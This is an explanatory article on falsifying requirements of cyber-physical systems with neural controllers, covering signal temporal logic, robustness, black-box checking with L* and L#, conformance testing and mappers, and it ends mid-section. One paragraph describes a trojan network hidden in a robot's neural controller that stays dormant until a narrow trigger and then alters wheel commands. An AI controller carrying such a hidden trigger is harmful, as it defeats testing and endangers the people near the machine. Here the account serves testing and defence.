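# Black-box checking and learning-based falsification of neural controllers

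## What does it mean to falsify a requirement of a system with a neural controller?

Falsification is a way of testing software-controlled machines. A tester writes down a requirement, such as that a car must stay below a certain speed, and searches for an input that makes the machine violate it. Black-box checking is a falsification method for systems whose internal workings the tester does not know. It builds a finite model from the system's responses, analyses the model for violations, and tests any it finds on the system itself. Researchers apply such methods to cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical equipment interact over time, as in cars, aircraft and robots. In a growing number of these systems, the controlling software is a neural network. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, describe such networks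 as increasingly common in robots, where they keep the machine on a path or hold it in a given position.

### A car in a closed loop

Suppose a neural network, called a neural controller, runs a car's cruise control. Many times a second, the network reads the car's speed, the engine's speed and the distance to the car in front, then outputs a throttle setting and a brake setting. The car responds, which changes the measurements the network reads next, so the controller and the car form a closed loop.

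The speed requirement applies to the whole control loop, so it can't be checked by examining the network alone. A slightly wrong throttle setting changes the speed, which changes everything the network reads afterwards. Over ten seconds the error may grow, or the network may correct it after the next reading. A requirement can also depend on the system's surroundings. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) gives the example of a rule that a test vehicle must not collide with pedestrians. Whether the rule is broken depends on how both the vehicle and the pedestrians move, so the tester has to simulate both.

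Throttle and brake are internal to this loop. What the tester gets to choose comes from outside: the speed the driver asks for, the slope of the road, what the car in front does, how fast everything is moving at the start. For a controller that reads a camera or a laser scanner the choice is more delicate. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), which tests a car with a trained neural controller on a track with randomly scattered obstacles, takes a description of the surroundings as the input and leaves the simulator to work out the sensor readings. (Feeding in arbitrary sensor readings would make little sense, since what a sensor picks up depends on where the car has just driven.)

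Testers often treat the whole loop as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. One reason is the size of the network. Corso and colleagues note that researchers can prove properties of small networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. The rest of the loop is also hard to analyse. Dang (2018) lists what a model of such a system may contain in a single function from input to output: differential equations, automata, look-up tables, delays and control programs. Such a function is too complex to solve by hand. A car maker may also have received the simulator from a supplier as a compiled program, without source code. The definition of a black box that Corso and colleagues use covers all of these cases, because it includes both systems whose model is unknown and systems whose model is too complex to reason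 about. A system can therefore count as a black box even if the engineer has all the network's weights.

### Signals, runs and requirements

A signal is one or more quantities that change over time, such as the speed of the car from second 0 to second 30. A run of the simulator takes a starting state x₀ and an input signal u and returns an output signal x. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) writes this as x = M(x₀, u), where M is the simulator.

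An input signal could have any shape, so testers usually fix its values at a few moments and interpolate between them. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a simulated car with an automatic transmission as their running example, and describe fifty seconds of driving with seven throttle values and three brake values. That model has no neural network, and the tester sets the throttle and brake directly. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, says that one simulation of a self-driving car takes at least several seconds, because such simulators run in roughly real time.

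"The car drives safely" is no use to a program that has to check thousands of runs. Most of the work on falsification therefore uses signal temporal logic, or STL, a language for requirements on real-valued signals. Its inventors had electronic circuits in mind: Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, describe it as an older logic of timed events plus numerical predicates. A predicate is a comparison such as "speed < 120". Formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that carry a time window from a to b:

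- **always(a, b) φ** means that φ holds at every moment of the window.
- **eventually(a, b) φ** means that φ holds at some moment of the window.
- **φ until(a, b) ψ** means that ψ holds at some moment of the window, and that φ holds up to that moment.

Strictly speaking "until" would be enough. "Eventually φ" is the same as "true until φ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ". (Authors differ on small points, such as whether φ must still hold at the very moment when ψ comes true. In Waga's definition it must, in that of Maler and Ničković it need not.)

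The requirement that the car's speed stay below 120 km/h for 30 seconds becomes always(0, 30) (speed < 120). Corso and colleagues give eventually(0, 100) (distance to goal < 10) for a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. They also express the absence of a near mid-air collision as the requirement that two aircraft are never both less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Operators can nest. One of the circuit requirements in Maler and Ničković is that whenever a trigger switches on, a signal must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and then stay there for at least 300 units. This requires an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always".

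### Robustness

Checking a run against a formula gives a yes or a no, but doesn't show how close the run came to changing that answer. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, plot two signals that satisfy the same rule, which is that whenever the signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. The first satisfies it by a wide margin, while the second satisfies it so narrowly that a little noise would make it break the rule. Slides from the Toyota Research Institute of North America assign a value of 5 to the first signal and 0.5 to the second.

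Such a number is called the robustness of the run. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards, in the version that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call standard:

- For a predicate, rewrite the comparison as a quantity that is positive when the comparison holds. "Speed < 120" becomes 120 − speed, and the robustness at time t is the value of that quantity at t.
- For "not φ", flip the sign of φ's robustness.
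- For "φ and ψ", take the smaller of the two robustness values. For "φ or ψ", take the larger.
- For "always φ", take the smallest value that φ's robustness reaches in the window. For "eventually φ", take the largest.
- For "φ until ψ", go through each moment t′ of the window and take the smaller of two numbers: the robustness of ψ at t′, and the lowest robustness of φ from the start up to t′. Then take the largest result over all t′.

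(For continuous signals, "smallest" and "largest" should read infimum and supremum, because a signal can approach a value without ever reaching it.)

Suppose the car's speed peaks at 112 km/h during the 30 seconds. The quantity 120 − speed is smallest at that peak, where it equals 8, so the run has robustness 8. If the speed had peaked at 123 km/h, the robustness would have been −3, and the run would have violated the requirement by 3 km/h.

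To illustrate "until", suppose the car must stay below 30 km/h until it has passed a school gate, which it must do within 15 seconds. Suppose also that the simulator returns a reading every five seconds.

| Time (s) | Speed (km/h) | 30 − speed | Lowest margin so far | Metres past the gate | Smaller of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | −60 | −60 |
| 5 | 24 | 6 | 6 | −30 | −30 |
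| 10 | 26 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 15 | 33 | −3 | −3 | 46 | −3 |

The largest entry in the last column is 4, so the run has robustness 4. The burst of speed at the end does not violate the requirement, since the car had already passed the gate. But the last column compares metres with kilometres per hour, and the calculation ignores the difference in units. Corso and colleagues list this as a known problem with robustness, because variables that happen to take large values can dominate the result. Rescaling the variables helps if the tester knows their ranges, but these may not be known in advance.

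Fainekos and Pappas prove, for a close relative of STL, that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. A robustness of 0 is inconclusive. For example, a run that reaches but never exceeds 120 satisfies "at most 120" and violates "below 120", but its robustness is 0 for both.

Fainekos and Pappas also prove that if a run has robustness 8, any other signal that stays less than 8 away from it at every moment gets the same verdict. In the speed example, every such signal also stays below 120. The computed robustness can be smaller than the true distance from violation, though. Suppose a signal stays at 0 and is required, at every moment, to lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. It could move anywhere between −2 and 2 without a violation, so its true distance from violation is 2. The recursive rules evaluate each interval separately,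 get 1 both times, and return 1. For runs that satisfy a formula made only of predicates, "and" and "always", Fainekos and Pappas show that the two distances are equal, so the 8 in the speed example is exact.

Computers record a signal only as samples, so the car might have reached 121 between two readings of 119. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions on how far the signal can move between samples under which a verdict on the samples also holds for the continuous signal. Without some such information, the robustness value applies only to the samples.

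### One bad run, infinitely many good ones

Falsifying a requirement φ means finding a starting state x₀ and an input signal u such that the output M(x₀, u) violates φ. In terms of robustness, this means finding a run with a value below zero. Because robustness measures how close a run is to violating φ, it can guide the search. Most falsifiers simply minimise it numerically by running the system, computing the robustness, changing the input and repeating.

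In the automatic-transmission example of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a peak of 119.6 within those 20 seconds, for a robustness of 0.42. A yes-or-no check would report only that the run is fine. The 0.42 shows how close it came. Full throttle all the way gives 120.2 and a robustness of −0.21, and the requirement is false. (The near miss also went over 120, a moment after the 20 seconds were up, when the requirement no longer applied.)

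Verification aims instead to prove that no input leads to a violation. A single violating run refutes the requirement, at least for the simulated system. Whether the real car would do the same depends on how accurately the simulator models it. However, no finite number of runs without a violation can prove the requirement, because the inputs form a continuum. If the slope of the road can be anything from 0 to 5 degrees, testing a thousand slopes still leaves infinitely many untested.

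A bound on how much the output can change when the input changes a little would close the gaps between tested inputs, but a black box comes with no such bound. Fainekos and Pappas point out that, with one, a run's robustness can show that nearby inputs also meet the requirement. If an engineer knew that a change of one degree in slope shifts the speed by at most 5 km/h at any moment, a run with robustness 8 would cover every slope within a degree of the one tested, and a few runs might cover the whole range of slopes.

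The gaps can hide a serious fault. Younesi and colleagues built a small extra network that an attacker could embed in the neural controller of a wheeled robot. It stays dormant until the robot's position and goal meet one very specific condition, then alters the commands to the wheels. A tester could run that robot for a long time, see only good driving, and wrongly conclude that it always drives well. Sabotage is an extreme case, but an ordinary trained network could also have an accidental fault that appears under equally narrow conditions.

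Formal verification of the whole loop would catch this, where it is possible. Corso and colleagues write that such methods can find failures when they exist and prove their absence otherwise, but often struggle with large problems because they consider every possible execution. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues add that the verification problem is undecidable for many practical systems, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. Falsification cannot prove that a system has no failures, but it works on any system that one can run.

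Falsification does not work on every requirement. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that some bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some good event eventually happens. A finite run can refute only safety properties. For example, no finite run can refute "The car eventually reaches its goal", because the car might still get there later. Adding a deadline makes the requirement falsifiable. If the car must reach its goal within 100 seconds, a run in which it has not done so by then refutes the requirement.

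### Finite models that a computer can check completely

When a system has finitely many states, a finite amount of work can determine whether a requirement holds for infinitely many inputs. Black-box checking relies on this.

The finite model it uses is a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, and a rule that gives an output and a next state for each combination of state and input letter. A letter is a symbol from a finite list. For the car, let the input letters be "fast" and "slow", for the speed that the driver asks for over the next ten seconds, and let the output be "ok" if the car's speed is below 120 and "over" otherwise. A crude machine might have three states, low, middle and high, and start in low. The letter "slow" always returns "ok" and leads to low. The letter "fast" returns "ok" in low and middle, and leads from low to middle and from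 middle to high. In high, "fast" returns "over" and the machine stays in high. The input word fast, fast, fast then produces ok, ok, over.

Requirements on such a machine need a logic of steps, usually linear temporal logic (LTL). Its basic statements are propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "ok". Like STL, it has "always", "eventually" and "until", but it also has "next", which refers to the following step. Waga observes that if the simulator records the signals at a constant rate, one can read an STL formula about the samples as an LTL formula. With one sample a second, for example, a window of 30 seconds becomes a window of 30 steps. This translation loses the margin, because a car at 119 and a car at 40 are both "ok".

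Model checking decides whether every output sequence a machine can produce satisfies an LTL formula, and returns a violating sequence if one exists. The toy machine has three states and two input letters, so it has six transitions, one of which outputs "over". To check "always ok", the checker finds a path from the starting state to that transition and returns the input word fast, fast, fast. There are infinitely many input words, but they all use the same six transitions, so checking those six covers every word. For more complicated formulas, the checker builds a second automaton that accepts exactly the sequences violating the formula, runs the two in step, and searches their combination, which is still finite, for a path that both allow.

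Waga restricts the formulas to safety properties, for which a violation always shows up after finitely many steps. The counterexample is therefore a finite input word, which a tester can run on the real system. This run is needed because the model checker checks only the learned machine, and the car may behave differently.

### What "learning" refers to

The word "learning" turns up all over this field, for activities with little in common.

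Before testing begins, an algorithm adjusts the weights of a neural network until the network drives acceptably, as with the obstacle-avoiding car in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*. The tester then treats the trained network as a fixed part of the system under test, whatever method produced it.

The tester performs automata learning, which involves no weights. An algorithm feeds chosen input words to the closed loop, records the outputs, and builds a Mealy machine that reproduces them. This is the learning in "learning-based testing", which Waga gives as another name for black-box checking. The machine describes the external behavior of the network and car together, so no part of it corresponds to the network. It also does not depend on the requirement, so a tester who learns it while checking one formula can reuse it for the next.

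Numerical models can also help with the search. A surrogate model approximates the system and takes less computation to run. The tool FlexiFal, from *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), trains neural networks in advance to stand in for the system during falsification. This is easy to confuse with testing a neural controller, since both involve a neural network. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) reverses the arrangement in the car example above: it tests ordinary control code and uses a neural network in place of the physics. A search policy chooses inputs to the system rather than approximating it. Corso and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, can produce a policy that reads the state of the simulated environment and picks the next disturbance, aiming to make the system fail. In the car example, such a policy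 might learn when the vehicle in front should brake.

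## How does black-box checking work?

Black-box checking learns a model of a system and starts model-checking it long before the model is correct. Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed the method in *Black Box Checking* (1999), and a journal version followed in 2002. They had in mind a buyer who must run acceptance tests on something like a telephone switch without seeing its design or code. The method combines algorithms that reconstruct an unknown automaton from its responses, model checkers, and conformance testing, which runs a system to see whether it behaves like a given automaton. Some of these techniques were already decades old.

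### The loop

The method makes four assumptions. The tester knows the input letters, and can reset the system to its one starting state before each run. The system is deterministic, so the same input word always produces the same outputs. The tester also knows some number n that is at least as large as the system's number of states. (This last assumption causes most of the trouble, and the method can do without it at a price.)

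The loop then goes as follows:

1. Run chosen input words on the system, record the outputs, and build a hypothesis, a Mealy machine that reproduces them.
2. Model-check the hypothesis against the requirement.
3. If the model checker returns a counterexample, run its input word on the system. If the system produces the predicted outputs, report a violation and stop. If it doesn't, the counterexample is spurious. Go back to step 1 and use the word to correct the hypothesis.
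4. If the hypothesis meets the requirement, run tests to see whether the system behaves like the hypothesis. If some word gives different outputs, go back to step 1 with that word. If none does, report that no violation turned up.

Even a spurious counterexample is useful, because it is a word on which the system and the hypothesis differ. Step 4 might need thousands of runs to find such a word, but the model checker finds it without running the system.

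The alternative is to learn the whole system first and model-check it once. Peled and colleagues calculate how many tests this would take by brute force. If two machines with at most n states differ, some word of at most 2n − 1 letters distinguishes them, so running all the words of that length identifies the machine. With two input letters and ten states, that is 2¹⁹ words, or about half a million. Much better learning algorithms exist, but Peled and colleagues object to the order of the work as much as to the amount. If an error light comes on in the third run, they see no reason to finish learning the system before reporting it. Nevertheless, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Quick Bug Detection through Black-Box Checking* that the large majority of applications run the model checker only on the final hypothesis.

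### How L* builds a hypothesis

For step 1, Peled and colleagues use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* relies on a teacher who can say how the unknown automaton responds to a given word and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Black-box checking has no teacher, so they run the system to get the first answer and use steps 3 and 4 as a substitute for the second.

L* was originally an algorithm for learning automata that accept or reject words. Groce, Peled and Yannakakis describe that version in *Adaptive Model Checking* and say it generalises easily to other outputs. The version for Mealy machines works as follows.

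The algorithm keeps an observation table. Each row is labeled with a prefix, a word that brings the system into some state, and each column with a suffix, a word to try from that state. To fill the entry for prefix s and suffix e, the tester resets the system, feeds it s and then e, and records the output for the last letter of e. At the start, the only prefix is the empty word ε, and the suffixes are the single input letters. The table also has a row for every one-letter extension of each prefix, so that the algorithm can determine which state each letter leads to.

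If two prefixes have different rows, they must have led to different states. If their rows are the same, they may have led to the same state, and L* supposes that they did until some run proves otherwise. Before it can turn the table into a machine, the table has to pass two checks:

- The table is **closed** if the row of every extended prefix also occurs among the main rows. If one doesn't, a letter leads to a state that the table has no main row for, and the algorithm promotes the extended prefix to a main row.
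- The table is **consistent** if any two main prefixes with the same row still have the same row after the same letter extends both. If they don't, the two prefixes led to different states after all. Some letter x followed by some existing suffix e tells them apart, so the algorithm adds xe as a new column.

Once both checks succeed, each distinct main row becomes a state of the hypothesis, and the row of ε becomes the starting state. From the state for prefix s, the letter x outputs the entry in row s, column x, and leads to the state whose row matches that of sx.

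When a counterexample to the hypothesis arrives, L* adds all its prefixes as main rows, fills in the new entries, and repeats the two checks. This always produces at least one new state. Since different rows mean different states, the hypothesis can never have more states than the system does, so a system with N states takes at most N hypotheses. (N here counts the states of the smallest machine with the same behaviour. States that no input can tell apart count as one.)

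### An example from start to finish

Suppose a system takes two inputs, a and b, which could stand for pressing and releasing the accelerator. It outputs "over" on the third and every later consecutive a, and "ok" otherwise. The requirement is that "over" never occurs twice in a row, which can be written in LTL as "always, if the output is 'over', then the next output is not 'over'".

L* begins with the main row ε, the extended rows a and b, and the columns a and b. All six entries are "ok" because none of the words is longer than two letters. The table is closed and consistent and has only one distinct row, so the first hypothesis has a single state that always outputs "ok".

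This machine never outputs "over", so it meets the requirement. The loop moves to step 4 and tests longer and longer words on the system until it reaches aaa. The hypothesis predicts ok, ok, ok, but the system returns ok, ok, over.

L* adds the prefixes a, aa and aaa as main rows. The table now fails the consistency check. The prefixes ε and a have the same row, "ok, ok", but appending a to each gives a and aa, whose rows differ because the row for aa begins with "over". The suffix aa therefore distinguishes ε from a, so L* adds it as a column.

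| Prefix | Suffix a | Suffix b | Suffix aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ok | ok | ok |
| a | ok | ok | over |
| aa | over | ok | over |
| aaa | over | ok | over |
| *b* | ok | ok | ok |
| *ab* | ok | ok | ok |
| *aab* | ok | ok | ok |
| *aaaa* | over | ok | over |
| *aaab* | ok | ok | ok |

The extended prefixes are in italics. Each of their rows matches a main row, so the table is closed. The prefixes aa and aaa have the same row, and still do after another a or another b, so it's consistent as well. There are three distinct main rows, and the second hypothesis therefore has three states:

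| State | On a | On b |
|---|---|---|
| no a yet (ε) | ok, go to "one a" | ok, stay |
| one a (a) | ok, go to "two or more" | ok, go to "no a yet" |
| two or more (aa) | over, stay | ok, go to "no a yet" |

The model checker looks for a path with two "over" outputs in a row. The shortest such path takes three a's to get the first "over" and a fourth to get the second, so the model checker returns aaaa. The tester runs aaaa on the system, which outputs ok, ok, over, over, so the system violates the requirement.

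The system had already violated the requirement. To fill the table entry for prefix aaa and suffix a, the tester had to run aaaa, and it recorded the second "over" without checking it, because the basic loop doesn't compare these runs with the requirement. Peled and colleagues remark that checking during the test would be sensible for simple properties. Pellen and colleagues do this with a runtime monitor, a small program that checks the outputs of every run against the requirement. In their experiments, black-box checking with the monitor needed on average 79% of the runs that it needed without one. In a few cases the monitor made checking slower, because they test several requirements at once. After the monitor refutes one requirement, the model checker stops producing spurious counterexamples for it, and these would have improved the hypothesis for the others.

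### Testing whether the hypothesis is right

In the example, testing simply reached aaa. A tester needs a systematic way to get there and some idea of when to stop. For this, Peled and colleagues use a procedure, often called the W-method, that M. P. Vasilevskii published in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978.

Let the hypothesis have m states, and let n be the assumed bound on the system's number of states. Every test word has three parts:

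- an access word, which leads the hypothesis into one of its states,
- a middle part, which is any word of at most n − m + 1 letters,
- a separating word, from a set chosen so that any two states of the hypothesis respond differently to at least one word in it.

The access and separating words alone show that the system has at least the m states of the hypothesis. If the system has at most n states, it has at most n − m extra ones, and the middle part is long enough to reach any of them and try one more letter there. The separating word then checks where that letter led. If the system stays within this bound and passes every test, it is equivalent to the hypothesis.

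The first hypothesis of the example has one state. Its only access word is ε, and there are no two states to separate, so the tests are just the middle parts. With n = 1, they are a and b. With n = 2, they are all the words of up to two letters, and the system returns "ok" for each. With n = 3, the suite includes aaa, which reveals a difference between the system and the hypothesis. A tester who had assumed two states would have stopped at two-letter words and reported that the system meets a requirement it violates.

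The three-state hypothesis has the access words ε, a and aa. The single separating word aa is enough, because it produces a different output from each state (ok–ok, ok–over and over–over). If the tester assumes that the system has only these three states, the middle part is one letter, which gives 3 × 2 = 6 words. If the tester assumes up to ten states, the middle part can be eight letters long, and middle parts of that length alone give 3 × 256 = 768 words.

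In general, with p input letters, Peled and colleagues give the total length of the test suite as

O(m² · n · p^(n − m + 1)).

There are m access words and up to m separating words, the power of p gives the number of middle parts, and each test has a length of order n. Groce and colleagues put n² · m in front instead, since they allow for up to n separating words, but this makes little difference because the power of p dominates. Each state added to the bound multiplies the size of the suite by the number of input letters. With two letters the suite doubles, but some of the systems that Pellen and colleagues test have up to 200 letters.

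Peled and colleagues run the suite with a bound of m, then m + 1, and so on up to n, so that a small difference turns up quickly. If a system with N states has a violation, the time to find it is of order N³ · p^N, plus a term that grows only linearly with n. If it has none, the tester needs further time of order N³ · p^(n − N + 1) to rule one out. With N = 3 states, p = 2 letters and a bound of n = 20, p^N is 8 and p^(n − N + 1) is 262,144. Overestimating n therefore adds little time when there is a violation and a great deal when there isn't. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid exponential growth in n.

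If no bound is available, the loop can run for as long as time allows. Any finite violation it finds is real regardless of the system's size, but the guarantee in step 4 no longer holds.

In practice, testing takes much of the time. Pellen and colleagues recall that learning a model of one real server for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, took two days, about half of which went to testing the final hypothesis. So tools often replace the exhaustive middle part with random letters. Pellen and colleagues use a tester of this kind, which could go on producing tests forever. It can reach deeper into the system than an exhaustive suite of the same size, but it offers no guarantee. Groce and colleagues use knowledge about the inputs to shrink the suite. For instance, if some letters stand for sending and receiving messages, the tester can count the messages in the queue and skip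 every word that tries to receive from an empty queue.

### Counterexamples that never end

Liveness properties, such as the requirement that "over" eventually occurs, have no finite counterexamples. For these properties, the model checker returns a lasso, which is a finite word u followed by a finite word v that repeats forever, so the counterexample cannot be run in full on a system.

Peled and colleagues use a finite test to confirm an infinite violation in a system with at most n states. The tester runs u, followed by n + 1 repetitions of v. If the outputs match the prediction throughout, the system must have been in the same state at the end of at least two repetitions, because there are more repetitions than states. The system is deterministic, so it will keep repeating the same cycle for as long as the tester repeats v.

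The argument stands or falls with n. Take the one-state hypothesis from the example, with the requirement that "over" must eventually occur. The model checker might return "a, forever". A tester who assumes n = 1 runs aa, sees ok, ok, and accepts the counterexample, although the very next a would have produced "over". With n = 3 the tester runs aaaa and sees the difference on the third letter. L* can then refine the hypothesis with aaa, and this time the word has cost no equivalence testing. (The requirement is false all the same. The word b, repeated forever, violates it.)

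Peled and colleagues note that if the tester has no bound on the number of states and gives up after r successful repetitions, either there must be a real violation or the system must have more than r states.

Meijer and van de Pol (2018), in *Sound Black-Box Checking in the LearnLib*, remove the guess by assuming that the tester can save the system's internal state and compare two saved states. The tester runs u, saves the state, and saves it again after every repetition of v. If two saved states are equal, the system can repeat the same behavior forever, so the violation is certain. In the example, a single b is enough because the count is 0 before and after it. If no two states match within a set number of repetitions, the lasso stays undecided and the checking loop moves on to equivalence testing. The procedure can therefore miss violations but never reports a false one.

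Pellen and colleagues object that a system is no longer quite a black box if the tester can compare its states. They restrict themselves to safety properties, where this problem does not arise. Comparing states would probably not help much for a car with a neural controller anyway, because the simulation's state includes speeds and positions as decimal numbers, and two moments will seldom agree to the last digit. Meijer and van de Pol later added a first step that takes less computation, in which the model checker looks for a finite violation of the safety part of a formula before it looks for lassos.

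### Starting from an old model

L* starts with no information about the system, which is wasteful if a model of an earlier version exists. Groce, Peled and Yannakakis addressed this case in 2002 with adaptive model checking. The old model may be wrong in places, because the system has changed or the model contained mistakes from the start. The tester model-checks it anyway and runs any counterexample on the current system. If the counterexample is spurious, L* begins learning with a table that already contains the old model's access words as rows, its separating words as columns, or both. All the entries come from fresh runs of the current system, so outdated information can slow learning but can't introduce errors. Groce and colleagues also prove that if the old model is exactly right, either set of words is enough for L* to recover it without any equivalence testing.

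They tried this on two models of a protocol that keeps copies of data in several computer memories in agreement. The larger model had 529 states and the smaller 136. With both kinds of head start, the time to refute one requirement on the larger system fell from 1,234 seconds to 195. For another requirement on the smaller system, it fell from 13,917 seconds to 7. (In the text they describe learning from scratch as 2.2 to 100 times slower. Their tables show a wider range, from about 1.2 times to about 2,000.)

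The one advantage of learning from scratch was that it found shorter counterexamples. On the smaller system, it refuted the first requirement with a word of 25 letters, while the adaptive method returned one of 114. On the larger system, it had learned only 258 of the 529 states when it found the first violation. Groce and colleagues explain that learning from scratch searches for an error with small, growing automata, while the adaptive method first builds a nearly complete model. They also describe a change that removes the adaptive method's head start. The new version works exactly as before, except that the user must first enter a security code. Nearly all of the old model is still correct, but none of it applies from the starting state.

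### Learning in smaller steps

L* has to fill its whole table before it can propose a hypothesis. If model checking is fast and running the system is slow, it makes sense to propose hypotheses more often, even poor ones, and use the model checker to find their faults. Karl Meinke and Muddassar Sindhu followed this idea in *Incremental Learning-Based Testing for Reactive Systems* (2011), and then in the tool LBTest, which they presented in *LBTest* (2013). *Algorithms and Tools for Learning-based Testing of Reactive Systems*, a thesis on the work behind the tool, reports that limitations in existing algorithms made new incremental ones necessary. One group of the new algorithms learns Kripke structures, which are automata whose states are labelled with the propositions that are true there.

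KTH's *Testing Tool : LBTest* says that LBTest automatically chooses test inputs, runs them, and decides whether each result is a pass or a failure. Meinke's *Learning-Based Testing* (2015) lists the tool's industrial trials, including one on a brake-by-wire system at Volvo, in which electronics rather than hydraulics carry the driver's command to the brakes. This system resembles the cyber-physical systems covered here, but its controller was conventional software. According to Pellen and colleagues, Meinke and Sindhu found each fault in one small benchmark, a model of an elevator, in between 0.003% and 7% of the time it took to learn the elevator completely.

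Generating hypotheses frequently is a drawback when the aim is a complete model, because each wrong hypothesis may require another long round of equivalence testing. This is less of a problem in black-box checking, because many of the corrections come from the model checker.

### L# and the current tools

The table in the worked example contains a lot of repetition. The prefixes aa and aaa lead to the same state, but each has its own row and extended rows. Filling the table takes ten separate runs, even if the tester records the output for every letter during a run.

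Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues introduced L# (pronounced "L sharp") in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021). It stores all the runs in a tree instead of a table. Each node stands for an input word, and each branch adds one letter. L* looks for prefixes that seem equivalent, whereas L# looks for nodes that are apart, meaning that some word has produced different outputs from them. Once two nodes are found to be apart, no later run can change that, whereas a supposed equivalence can still be overturned.

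In the example, the single run aaa, with outputs ok, ok, over, proves that the system has at least three states. The letter a returned "ok" from the root and from the node a, but "over" from the node aa, so aa is apart from both. The word aa returned ok, ok from the root and ok, over from the node a, so these two are also apart. Four more runs show where the other transitions lead. The run baa shows that b leads from the root back to the root, because aa then returns ok, ok, which only the root gives. The runs abaa and aabaa do the same for the other two states, and aaaa, which extends aaa, shows that a further a changes nothing. These four runs determine the same three-state machine as the ten runs behind the table.

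The theoretical saving is smaller than it looks here. Vaandrager and colleagues state that L# has the same asymptotic complexity as the best earlier algorithms. In practice, it benefits from adaptive distinguishing sequences, which are tests that choose each input based on the outputs so far. Such a test can tell many candidate states apart in one run. They describe their prototype as competitive with existing algorithms.

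Many of these algorithms are available in LearnLib, a free Java library that, according to TU Dortmund's *StdLearnLib*, dates back to 2003. *LearnLib* (Frohme, Howar and Steffen, 2025) lists L*, L# and several others, including TTT, which removes redundant rows and handles very long counterexamples well. For equivalence testing, the library offers the W-method, less demanding and randomised variants of it, and random words. Meijer and van de Pol added black-box checking by connecting the model checker LTSmin to the library as another equivalence test. A user can put it first in a chain, so that the W-method runs only when the model checker finds no more counterexamples.

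Research software of this kind tends not to last. Frohme and colleagues list abandoned learning libraries and find only one besides LearnLib in active development, the Python library AALpy. The package index MvnRepository dates LearnLib version 19.0.0 to 13 August 2026, eighteen months after version 0.18.0.

### How much early checking saves

For a long time, the only evidence for the original idea of model-checking every hypothesis, not just the last, was isolated results like the one for the elevator. Pellen and colleagues tested the idea more broadly, using L# as the learner and AALpy as the base. They ran the loop against simulations of 77 Mealy machines that earlier researchers had learned from real software, mostly implementations of security and Bluetooth protocols and industrial controllers. Together, the machines had 310 known violations of their requirements.

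For the 118 violations where the same learner could also learn the full model, learning first and checking afterwards took about 252,000 runs on average, while black-box checking took about 4,000. On individual violations, black-box checking needed an average of 3% as many runs, and never more than 53%. Over fifty repetitions with different random seeds, it found 304 of the 310 violations at least once, and about 278 per repetition on average.

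The hypotheses were tiny when they did their work. The systems had 210 states on average, and the hypotheses that exposed the violations had 17. In one case, a machine with 3,966 states violated 5 of its 17 requirements, and hypotheses with about 14 states were enough to show all five. The model checker accounted for only 9% of the computing time. (It would be a smaller share still with real systems, which respond far more slowly than simulated automata.)

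Black-box checking loses most of its advantage over plain learning when there is no violation to find. For 43 systems that met at least one of their requirements, it needed on average 92% as many runs as plain learning, and for some systems it needed more runs than plain learning. This fits the analysis of Peled and colleagues, in which equivalence testing accounts for almost all the work of ruling out a violation.

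Pellen and colleagues also compared black-box checking with a tester that learns no automaton. This tester picks inputs at random, records which ones it has tried after each input sequence, and checks the outputs against the requirement. Black-box checking found all 48 violations, while the random tester found 32 with ten times as many tests. The random tester did well on violations that take a few steps to reach but found deeper ones only occasionally. The comparison somewhat favors black-box checking, since Pellen and colleagues chose violations that it could find with low to moderate effort, though they did so because the random tester had done much worse in preliminary trials.

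These systems are easier to check than a car would be, for two reasons. First, Pellen and colleagues knew the correct automaton, so they could stop equivalence testing as soon as the hypothesis matched it, which nobody can do with a real black box. Second, every system in the set came from automata learning, so it was already a finite automaton with a fixed list of input letters, unlike a car, whose speed and throttle have no such list.

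## How is a system with continuous signals made learnable as a finite automaton?

L* and its successors need a finite list of input letters and read back output letters, but a simulated car takes a throttle signal that can have any value from 0 to 100 at any moment and returns a real-valued speed. The tester therefore puts a mapper between the learner and the simulator. It converts the learner's input letters into signals and the simulator's output signals into letters.

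FalCAuN, Masaki Waga's tool for black-box checking of cyber-physical systems, leaves the design of the mapper to its user. Waga splits it into two functions. The input mapper gives each letter one value for every input signal. The output mapper takes a reading of the output signals and returns the set of predicates that are true of it. Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, describe the typical choice: the letters are a few actual input values, and the predicates are comparisons such as "speed < 120". Both functions are stateless, so a letter means the same value whatever came before it. (Mappers for network protocols often need a memory, for example to put the right sequence number on each message.)

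### Two throttle values and two brake values

Waga tests the automatic-transmission model, whose throttle ranges from 0 to 100 and whose brake ranges from 0 to 325. He allows only the extreme values, which gives four letters:

| Letter | Throttle | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| coast | 0 | 0 |
| accelerate | 100 | 0 |
| brake | 0 | 325 |
| both | 100 | 325 |

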